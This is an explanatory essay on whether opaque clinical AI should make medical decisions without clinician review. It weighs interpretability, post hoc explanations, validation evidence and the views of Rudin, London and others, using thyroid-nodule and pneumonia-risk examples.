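# Should AI make clinical decisions alone if its decisions cannot be explained?

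## What it means to explain a clinical AI's decision and to keep a human in the loop

Clinical AI is software that applies patterns learned from medical data to an individual patient and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Radiologists use it on scans, emergency departments use it to score risk, and primary care doctors use it to draft notes and replies. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that two thirds of health care professionals in an American Medical Association (AMA) study said they had brought AI into their work.

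Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people cannot usefully trace how the model gets from input to output. Health authorities have responded mainly by asking clinicians to check the output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before it takes effect, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues note in *Clinician in the loop* (2026). Doctors, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how useful that check is when the clinician has no reliable explanation for the output, and about whether patients would do better if the AI decided alone.

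### A disputed nodule

Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in the BMJ, describe an ordinary case. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid, a hormone gland in the neck, by ultrasound and finds a nodule that she thinks is a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer, and she cannot tell why. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a biopsy, and perhaps an operation, for a harmless lump. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and justify in writing why she did not biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient is treated late and she may be liable for the delay. Deferring to the tool is less work and probably easier to defend afterwards, even when her own reading of the ultrasound points the other way.

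Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call such disagreements "particularly thorny". Part of the difficulty is that each side may have evidence the other lacks. The clinician has examined the patient, and the model may have learned from far more nodules than she will ever see. She needs some way to tell whether the tool's flag is a mistake, and many people hope that an explanation would give her one.

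### In, on and out of the loop

The thyroid tool is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk estimate or recommendation and leaves the decision to her. The output of autonomous clinical AI takes effect for a patient without a clinician reviewing that case first. Utah was the first US state to let a chatbot renew a patient's prescriptions with no doctor involved, and the state's medical board wants the pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). State officials waived the rules that would have prevented the pilot, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). By October the experiment included pilots by four companies: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

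People can have three roles in relation to such a system, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions close to the ones used here. With a human in the loop, a clinician reviews each AI output before it affects the patient. In radiology, this usually means that a radiologist reads and edits the AI's output before it enters the patient's record, as *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes.

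With a human on the loop, the AI acts first, while people monitor it, take escalated cases and audit some decisions afterwards. The system escalates a case by handing it to a clinician when the case is uncertain or outside the system's permitted range. For example, a model might identify patients at risk and start a standard outreach procedure, and staff would later review flagged or sampled cases.

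With the human out of the loop, nobody routinely reviews individual decisions, before or after. An example would be a model that triggers a predefined, low-risk action. Even then, Poursoltan and colleagues keep people available to resolve escalated cases and watch for harm. Systems with a human "on" or "out of" the loop both count as autonomous, and the practical difference is whether anyone reviews decisions that the system did not escalate. Poursoltan and colleagues add that more automation is not inherently the goal, and that prior review may remain the right arrangement permanently for many uses.

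These terms are also used in other senses. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, found no standard terminology in their systematic review, and they cite one scheme with five positions, including humans "over", "under" and "along" the loop. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, go further and place "autonomous" and "decision support" systems on a continuum, since hardly any algorithm works without people involved. That is a fair description of hospitals, but for the argument about removing the clinician, it is still useful to draw a sharp line between cases where someone looks at the patient's case before the output takes effect and cases where no one does.

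*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance on a US statute, lists four criteria that decision support software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single lab result. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The thyroid tool fails the first criterion because it analyses ultrasound images, so it remains a device under FDA oversight.

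The guidance also shows what the FDA means by "basis." The agency asks for a plain-language account of the tool's method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, along with relevant facts about the patient and any missing inputs. Most of this describes the tool in general, so an endocrinologist could read all of it and still not know why the tool flagged a particular nodule.

### Three things that pass for an explanation

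An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, give decision trees and linear regression as examples. Thyroid specialists already use a similar scheme, TI-RADS, which grades a nodule on features such as its margins and its brightness on the scan to help them choose between biopsy and follow-up. *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* notes that disagreement over a single feature can change the score. If a program listed its grade for each feature, an endocrinologist could find the one she disputed. But if a black box graded the margins, she would still not know how it reached that grade.

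A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a heat map over the image or a list of weighted features. The black box still makes the decision. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, describe the explanation as a second, readable function that "closely approximates" the black box. An approximation can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the model's output.

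Suppose the thyroid tool produced a heat map that highlighted the nodule. Cinà and colleagues explain why the endocrinologist would learn less from this than it seems. Single pixels mean nothing by themselves, and nobody has access to the higher-level patterns the model builds from them. She would see a nodule in the highlighted area, but the model may have responded to an irrelevant feature in the same place. Cinà and colleagues think explanations are more useful for health records, where each input has a plain meaning. If a method highlights a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician can at least consider whether those values make the prediction sensible.

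Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give reasons in fluent prose. Many of them generate intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Unlike a heat map, this text comes before the answer and feeds into it, often making it more accurate. But Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn against treating the text as an explanation. The steps that the model writes down may not be the process that produced the answer, and the user may see only a summary of them, sometimes written by a smaller model. A clinician who reads "the margins are irregular, therefore malignancy is likely" can check that claim about the nodule against the scan, but she can't assume that it faithfully reports why the model gave its answer.

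Even a faithful explanation would not by itself give a person control over an AI system. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Explanations mostly help with knowledge of the system, and reading them may take up some of the time needed to assess its outputs.

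### Counting the errors

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test like the thyroid tool is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, according to *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, 2026). This example assumes 100 nodules, of which 10 are cancers (the top of that range), and an imaginary tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

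| | Cancer (10) | Benign (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 9 | 18 |
| Tool clears | 1 | 72 |

Of the 27 nodules the tool flags, only 9 are cancers. Benign nodules are so common that a tool can be right about most nodules and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch the tenth cancer but raise more false alarms, which can also harm patients. *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which up to half of the nodules that doctors had sampled by needle proved benign, and some of those patients went on to have unnecessary surgery. Even a correct flag may not help the patient, because most thyroid cancers found this way are tiny and slow-growing and rarely affect survival, as Moorthy notes. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well the tool sorts nodules, but they don't measure how patients fare.

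The endocrinologist in the loop can fail in two ways. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong; here she would send a patient for biopsy although the scan plainly showed a cyst. Wrongful override is rejecting a correct AI output; here she would miss a cancer.

If she approves everything, the results are the same as the AI's alone. If she thinks the tool raises too many false alarms and rejects a third of its flags, but cannot tell true flags from false ones, she will on average discard 6 false alarms and 3 cancers. Specificity rises from 80% to about 87%, sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%, and still only a third of the remaining flags are cancers. Her review adds information only if she rejects false flags at a higher rate than true ones, or is better than chance at finding the missed cancer among the 73 nodules the AI cleared.

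### The argument for removing the clinician

The case for letting the AI decide alone because its decisions resist explanation needs four premises.

1. Explanations do not equip clinicians to catch the AI's errors.
2. Review by a clinician who cannot catch errors does not improve decisions and may worsen them.
3. The AI alone is safe enough, and something else can replace whatever the clinician otherwise did for safety.
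4. Removing the clinician costs nothing else of comparable weight.

The opening premises have serious support. The Regulatory Review reports that clinicians often fail to spot flawed or biased models even when they have explanatory tools. A Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues holds that review "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals", in the words of HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026). But there is a gap between premise 1 and premise 2. The endocrinologist can examine and question the patient, and she has her own scan, so she might catch the tool's errors without any explanation, in which case premise 2 would not be true of her.

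Even if both premises are true, they do not establish premise 3, because they concern the clinician and premise 3 concerns the machine. Only validation can show that the AI is safe, which means testing it on patients it was not built on, ideally where and how it will be used. If the tool from the table moved to a second hospital with different ultrasound machines and missed 4 cancers in 10 there instead of 1 in 10, the second hospital should switch it off. Yet premises 1 and 2 would hold equally well in both hospitals, because their clinicians would be equally unable to see the tool's mistakes.

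The scenario is realistic. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or equipment used to build a model and those it is later used with. The study of AI measurements of thyroid nodules mentioned above warns of this problem between ultrasound vendors and devices. The Regulatory Review describes a pneumonia detector that worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others because it had learned features of the building's physical environment.

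Even if evidence shows that AI alone outperforms AI plus clinician, AI alone may still not be good enough. Emanuel and colleagues, who argue for AI-alone care in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), claim that AI alone surpasses the combination when it is already "consistently superior" to humans alone. Whether it is superior, and at which tasks, needs separate proof.

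The second half of premise 3 is easy to overlook. A clinician who cannot judge the tool's reading of a nodule may still notice that the scan belongs to another patient, or that this patient is too frail for surgery. Premise 4 covers whatever else she contributes. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA lists human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology among a physician's enduring responsibilities. The article also reports that the question of who is liable for an AI's errors remains largely open. Emanuel and colleagues cite deskilling, the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on a machine, as a reason to expect the AI's lead over doctors to grow, but it is also a reason to worry about who will take the escalated cases.

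There are four views in this debate. Cinà and colleagues hold that clinicians must be able to understand why the machine acts as it does, and that clinical testing alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. The philosopher Alex John London, whose position Lack and colleagues summarise, holds that good clinical evidence justifies using a tool, just as doctors prescribe drugs that work for reasons no one fully understands. Emanuel and colleagues hold that AI should decide alone in the cognitive parts of medicine where it outperforms doctors, because a human who steps in to correct it will probably make the results worse. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II, whose article is presented in The Regulatory Review, holds that regulators and health care institutions should check the AI, because most individual clinicians have neither the expertise nor the time.

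## The view that a clinician must be able to understand the AI

The first response to black boxes in medicine was a demand for "explainable AI", according to *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022). *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) makes one of the broadest cases for explainability, drawing on technology, law, medicine and ethics, and calls it "a necessary characteristic of clinically applied AI systems".

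Some people who hold this view would accept a post hoc explanation of a black box, while others would replace the black box with an interpretable model. Their main arguments concern responsibility, detecting errors, and the claim that medicine would lose little accuracy without black boxes.

### Answering for a decision without the means to judge it

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument from responsibility.

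1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who can fairly be blamed for it.
2. If an AI system contributed to the decision, that person usually has to be a human in the loop.
3. Nobody is directly responsible for a decision unless she is in a position to know what she is doing when she makes it.
4. Someone who disagrees with a black box, and whose own reasons are not conclusive, is not in that position.
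5. So the human in the loop needs an explanation of the system's output.

The case for a human in the loop is that it is hard to blame anyone else for an AI system's bad output. Many people build, approve and buy the system, and often none of them could have foreseen that output. The developers may even have built the best system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem of disagreement with a hiring decision. A manager ranks a Black woman among his top three applicants, but an accredited AI system leaves her out. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon move to better jobs. The manager cannot tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. The endocrinologist assessing the disputed thyroid nodule is in a similar position. In *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine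 relationship* (2025), Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile think that opacity may force physicians to either rely on an output fully or disregard it. They consider it unfair to expect a physician to evaluate something she does not understand, usually in very little time.

The weakest step is the claim that the choice is arbitrary, because a clinician who knows how often the tool has been right can use that record to decide. Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that in fields like hiring it is hard to establish who was right. Medicine often has better evidence, since pathologists can eventually tell whether many of the suspicious nodules were cancers.

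Even so, the endocrinologist needs to know how often flagged nodules are cancers when she would have called them benign cysts. If a third of all flagged nodules are cancers, the share may be much lower in this group. A hospital could measure that share by recording her reading and the tool's, then following up the patients. She could then justify ordering a biopsy, or not ordering one, without knowing why the tool flagged this nodule.

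The argument shows that a hospital should not require a clinician to approve an AI's outputs without any means of assessing them and then blame her for the errors. But an explanation is only one possible remedy. The hospital could instead give her good performance data, or it could stop blaming her, which raises the legal question of who would be liable. An explanation that misrepresents how the AI reached its output would not help, because she still would not know the output's real basis.

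### The model that thought asthma was protective

The best-known argument that clinicians need to understand an AI to detect its errors comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. A less accurate but interpretable system learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

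Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. But a model that used this pattern to decide admissions would have sent asthmatic patients home, without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as deleting asthma from the inputs, but they worried more about faults they had not found. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each of the patient's features. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could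 correct that weight by hand.

The argument has three premises.

1. Medical records show how patients fared under the treatment they received, so a model can learn a pattern that is true of the records and dangerous as advice.
2. Testing the model on further patients from the same records will not expose the pattern, because those patients received the same treatment.
3. A readable model lets people who know medicine find such patterns and remove them.

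The second premise matters because it describes how a model can pass an accuracy test and still be dangerous. A trial in which the model decided admissions could expose the fault, but patients might die in the process.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible readable model, trained and tested on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model has a graph for each feature that converts the patient's value into points, and ten more graphs for pairs of features, so anyone can look up what each feature contributed. It adds the points to a baseline and converts the total, *s*, into a probability of death, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to at least about 23%.

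In this model, asthma also lowered the predicted risk. Its graphs showed two similar patterns that the original project had missed, one for chronic lung disease and one for a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

This is good evidence for inspecting models before anyone uses them, but weaker evidence that a clinician needs an explanation for each patient. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the original project, the developers, rather than a clinician treating a patient, noticed the asthma rule and asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting.

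Amann and colleagues argue that even a validated system will make errors, and that a clinician who can see which factors drove an output can judge whether those factors make clinical sense. They compare AI with laboratory tests, such as blood tests, which doctors understand in general even though they cannot explain an individual result. They think this general level of explanation may be enough for some low-risk uses of AI, but that other uses would need an explanation of each prediction. They expect explanations of individual predictions to help mostly with systematic errors, such as those that affect a group missing from the training data, and much less with random ones.

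Reading a model also has limits. People notice a pattern when it contradicts something they know, as the asthma rule did, but they may miss a false pattern that sounds plausible. A model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the risk. They also warn against treating the graphs as evidence of causes, since even a perfectly readable model captures only correlations.

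### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in four steps that explaining black boxes is the wrong goal (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018).

1. Because a post hoc explanation only approximates the black box, it will sometimes be wrong, and its users cannot tell when.
2. People should not rely on such explanations for decisions that can ruin lives.
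3. An interpretable model needs no such approximation, because its explanation is the calculation itself.
4. For most high-stakes problems, it is possible to build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.

Rudin points out that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation can also closely match a black box's outputs and still be wrong about how it reaches them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a readable model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with inputs such as age and criminal history. She also shows that, for a photograph of a husky, the heat map of the evidence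 for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

An interpretable model also helps clinicians take into account what they know, which often includes facts the model does not use. A doctor who can see how a pneumonia score is calculated can check whether it includes her patient's kidney failure, and adjust her judgement if it does not. With a black box, she might count the kidney failure twice or leave it out.

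In the second step of her argument, Rudin writes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations and therefore cannot trust the black box. She is right about the explanations, but the conclusion about the black box does not follow. A wrong explanation does not make the black box less accurate, and people can measure that accuracy separately. Whether her argument also counts against using the black box depends on whether something better is available.

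The fourth step is therefore crucial. Rudin's evidence includes three rules, using only age, sex and prior offences, that predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS did with more than 130 inputs. She also expects similar results elsewhere because many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

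The medical models of Caruana and colleagues support her view. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which for the pneumonia data is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
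| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Graphs for features and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model did better on one task and about equally well on the other. But readable models vary in accuracy. On another of the original project's pneumonia datasets, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Rudin acknowledges that accurate readable models take more work and expertise to build. These comparisons are also more than a decade old.

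Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, describes a stricter version of the ban, in which whoever deploys a black box must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. That is unsurprising, since a developer who tries and fails to build such a model has hardly proved that nobody could. The reporting rule is more practical, and it would show buyers how much accuracy they gain by accepting a black box.

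### Images, free text and language models

Most of this evidence comes from tables, where each column, unlike a pixel in a scan, already means something to a doctor.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of earlier images, called prototypes. The network selects prototypes for each category during training. It then scores how closely parts of the new image resemble them, and the weighted scores determine the category. A thyroid tool of this kind might show that it matched a nodule's margin to that of an earlier nodule that proved malignant. The endocrinologist could then compare the two margins and disagree with the match.

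Rudin reports that such interpretable networks, including one that identifies birds, have been about as accurate as the black boxes from which her collaborators derived them, though they are harder to train. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers interpretable design the most promising answer to opacity in medicine and cites a case-based network for breast masses on mammograms. Amann and colleagues, however, think that traditional readable methods perform worse than neural networks for many uses. Interpretable design may therefore slightly reduce accuracy on images, but there is less evidence for images than for tables.

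These networks are also only partly interpretable. The endocrinologist can see which two margins the network matched but not why it rated them as similar, because the network learns its own measure of similarity.

Free text raises a related problem. The data on returning patients included summaries of doctors' notes, converted into features that the model could add up. The result shows that a readable model can work well with notes in this form. But the comparison did not include a model that read the original notes, so it does not show how much useful information was lost in the conversion.

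It is unclear what interpretability would mean for large language models. Rudin describes a model as interpretable if people have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject, and she notes that people can handle only about seven items at once. A model that answers open questions in prose has no comparably short structure.

A language model could extract facts from the notes, such as a history of asthma or a temperature of 39°C, and a scoring system that clinicians can read could then calculate the risk. The extraction would still be unexplained, but a clinician could check each fact against the record. This would suit a narrow task like assessing pneumonia risk much better than an open-ended conversation about symptoms.

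A weaker demand is that the AI justify its conclusions rather than explain them. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A language model might justify a diagnosis by pointing to findings and guidelines that a doctor can verify, even if the text does not report how the model reached its answer. In treating a patient, the doctor may find this more useful than an accurate account of how the model works. But someone who accepts this no longer requires clinicians to understand the AI, only to be able to check its conclusions.

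### When a less accurate tool might help patients more

Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability even where it reduces accuracy somewhat. They argue that a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly, and that experts tend to reject advice from algorithms they find opaque.

A less accurate model could lead to better care if doctors follow it more often. To take invented numbers, suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 95% and an interpretable model in 90%. If doctors follow the black box half the time and the interpretable model nine times in ten, regardless of whether the model is right, they will be right in 87.5% of cases with the black box and 89% with the interpretable model.

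The argument depends on how doctors behave, and Giorgetti and colleagues cite an experiment in which explained AI advice influenced doctors no more than unexplained advice. It also depends on a doctor being involved in the decision. In the invented example, the black box alone would be right in 95% of cases, which gives anyone who accepts these numbers a reason to remove the doctor. Hatherley and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They object only to a blanket preference for accuracy, not to all opaque AI, and they accept that medicine already relies on drugs whose workings nobody understands.

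Amann and colleagues argue from the patient's side that a system designed to maximise survival may suit a patient badly if she cares more about avoiding suffering, and that she cannot discover the mismatch if nobody can tell her what the system takes into account. They also worry about informed consent, since a doctor cannot explain a recommendation she does not understand. These concerns are real, but plain documentation would address part of them. A developer can state that a model predicts five-year survival, and a doctor can tell the patient this, even if nobody can explain how the model reached an individual prediction.

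### What follows for removing the clinician

Like people who would remove the clinician, Rudin thinks explanations of black boxes are a poor safeguard, but she would remove the black box instead. On this strict version of the view, a high-stakes system that nobody can understand should not be used when an equally accurate interpretable one exists, even if a clinician reviews its outputs.

The pneumonia case supports her at least in part, because removing the doctor would not have made the neural networks safer. If they had decided admissions alone, they would probably have sent asthmatic patients home. A doctor reviewing those decisions might well have objected without needing an explanation, because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

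Once experts have read, corrected and validated an interpretable risk score, the argument from error detection gives little reason for a clinician to review every result. Only the argument from responsibility supports involving a person in every decision, and Baum and colleagues allow exceptions. They accept that full automation may be justified when there is no time for an explanation, when the stakes are very low, or perhaps when the people affected receive compensation for having nobody to hold responsible, but they expect such cases to be limited.

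Amann and colleagues allow a wider exception, writing that performance is sufficient only where it is "not possible to provide explainability". That would cover the black boxes that are hardest to replace, possibly including some that read scans and many that work with language. The case for using those systems would have to rest on how well they perform in tests.

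## The view that tested accuracy matters more than explanation

Alex John London argued in 2019 that clinical AI should be judged by its test results, whether or not anyone can explain it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found that authors repeatedly referred to London on one side of the debate and Luciano Floridi on the other. Floridi wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The publications disagreed, and opinion did not shift towards either side over the six years they cover.

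### London's argument from medicine's own record

London thinks medicine can rarely offer the kind of explanation people expect from experts, though he agrees that such explanations are valuable. A structural engineer, for example, can say why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the causes at work in it. Her explanation also lets other people question her decision and hold her to account.

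1. Doctors often do not know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood.
2. The theories that doctors do have are often wrong.
3. Where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is better evidence that something works than a theory of why it should.
4. AI is no different, so doctors should judge a system by its tested accuracy on a specific task, compared with the alternatives.

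London has plenty of evidence for the second step. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed this was false. Another trial gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped it early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

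He adds that doctors' decisions are also fairly hard to explain. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for someone older or sicker than the patients in the trials relies on associations that she may be unable to state, and an equally qualified colleague might judge differently. She can give reasons afterwards, but they may not be what led to her decision. An algorithm's accuracy, at least, is easy to measure.

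London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because less accurate tests lead to missed diseases and needless procedures. He makes an exception where there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the loss of accuracy. A simpler model might qualify if doctors ignore good advice from systems they find opaque, as Hatherley and colleagues suggest.

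Blackman and Veerapen try to show mathematically that a demand for explainability can never raise the best achievable accuracy. The explainable algorithms for a task, *E*, are a subset of all the algorithms for it, *A*, so the best member of *E* cannot beat the best member of *A*:

max accuracy in *E* ≤ max accuracy in *A*

The most accurate possible model is at least as accurate as the most accurate readable one, but the two can be equal, and Rudin expects them to be roughly equal for most high-stakes problems. Developers also have to choose among the models they have built, and in the comparison by Caruana and colleagues, the best readable model predicted deaths from pneumonia slightly better than either black box.

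London also responds to the pneumonia case. He thinks a model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death was right about who dies under standard care, which is what its data could show. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who can safely go home. To avoid such mistakes, he argues, people should understand what the data can support and use the model only for the task on which they have tested it.

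This is a persuasive account of what went wrong. Anyone who asked how hospitals had treated the patients in the records could have predicted faults of this kind, for asthma and for every other condition, without examining a model. But the hospitals wanted help deciding whom to admit, and validating a model for that purpose would require a trial in which it influenced who was sent home. Such a trial would be much safer if doctors could overrule the model, so even someone who cares only about test results has a reason to keep a human in the loop during testing.

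London's standard is also stricter than the word "accuracy" suggests. He wants regulators to limit each system to specific uses, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on several sets of data, look for situations in which it stops working, and compare it with current care in trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Audits would continue after release.

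### Believing a result without seeing how it came about

London's argument leaves open why a good record should justify trust in the next result. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) answers this with a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The paper's example is an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even though none of them can follow the calculation.

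The theory distinguishes reliability from luck. Suppose two systems have each chosen correctly between two possible answers for ten patients in a row. One is right 95% of the time in the long run. The other guesses, and would get ten in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts. For the eleventh patient, the reliable system has a 95% chance of being right, while the lucky one has a 50% chance. Their records so far are identical, so staff need other evidence to tell them apart.

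Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations:

- developers have checked the system against known solutions and against experimental data;
- its results do not depend on arbitrary features of how they built it;
- it has a history of successes, and of failures that people know about;
- experts in the field have assessed it.

They also argue that a post hoc explanation cannot replace this evidence. A heat map, for example, comes from a second algorithm, and a doctor who cannot follow the first usually cannot follow the second, so she would need a reason to trust it too. This seems right, but it does not count against interpretable models, which need no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma suggest that building only interpretable models might defeat the purpose of having AI, but the pneumonia results make that doubtful for data in tables.

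Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely consistent. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma in one place call transparency necessary for reliability, although they mainly argue that doctors can do without it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma present reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. They also say that others may add to their list of evidence for reliability, and that they have not ranked the items on it. This is a weakness in practice, because a hospital could call a system reliable because experts endorsed it and a few installations went smoothly, without the trials that London would require.

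### Explanations that only seem to help

Two articles from 2021 argue that requiring explanations might do harm. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) say they think current methods are unlikely to win clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decisions are about individual patients. According to Cinà and colleagues' account of their reasoning, explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but a user dealing with a single patient often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer rigorous validation, both on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere.

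Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call the harm of post hoc explanations "ersatz understanding". A doctor who reads one thinks she understands the black box, but the rationale may have no causal connection with the output. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. Someone investigating an error may also follow the explanation to the wrong cause. How often such explanations mislead clinicians in practice has to be measured by experiment.

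Rudin makes much the same criticism and concludes that medicine should stop using black-box models. Babic and colleagues would mostly keep using them, but without the explanations. They accept that simple models do well on small, orderly sets of patient records, but expect them to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they have good reason to trust it because they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts scrutinise it.

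They make one exception, for a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and uses an AI's predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one. In that case they would choose an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because a fair procedure requires the hospital to set out its rules and reasons in advance. Others who favour accuracy could accept this exception, but they would then have to say which other decisions are like allocating dialysis. Admission to intensive care is an obvious candidate.

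### Where a model differs from a drug

The comparison with drugs conflates not knowing how a treatment works with not knowing why it was chosen. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium does not know how it works in the brain, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. Chan, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, makes this objection and points out that the doctor could decide against lithium if the patient's age or ethnicity were very unusual among the people in the trials. When a black box chooses the treatment, the choice itself may be impossible to explain.

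Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can just as well compare her patient with the patients whose data trained the model. She can if the developer publishes a description of those patients, but she also has to know which differences matter. Doctors have a rough idea of which patients a drug might harm, because they know something about kidneys and livers. They have much less idea of what might make an image model fail, and the cause may have nothing to do with the patient. In another passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, Grote mentions a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

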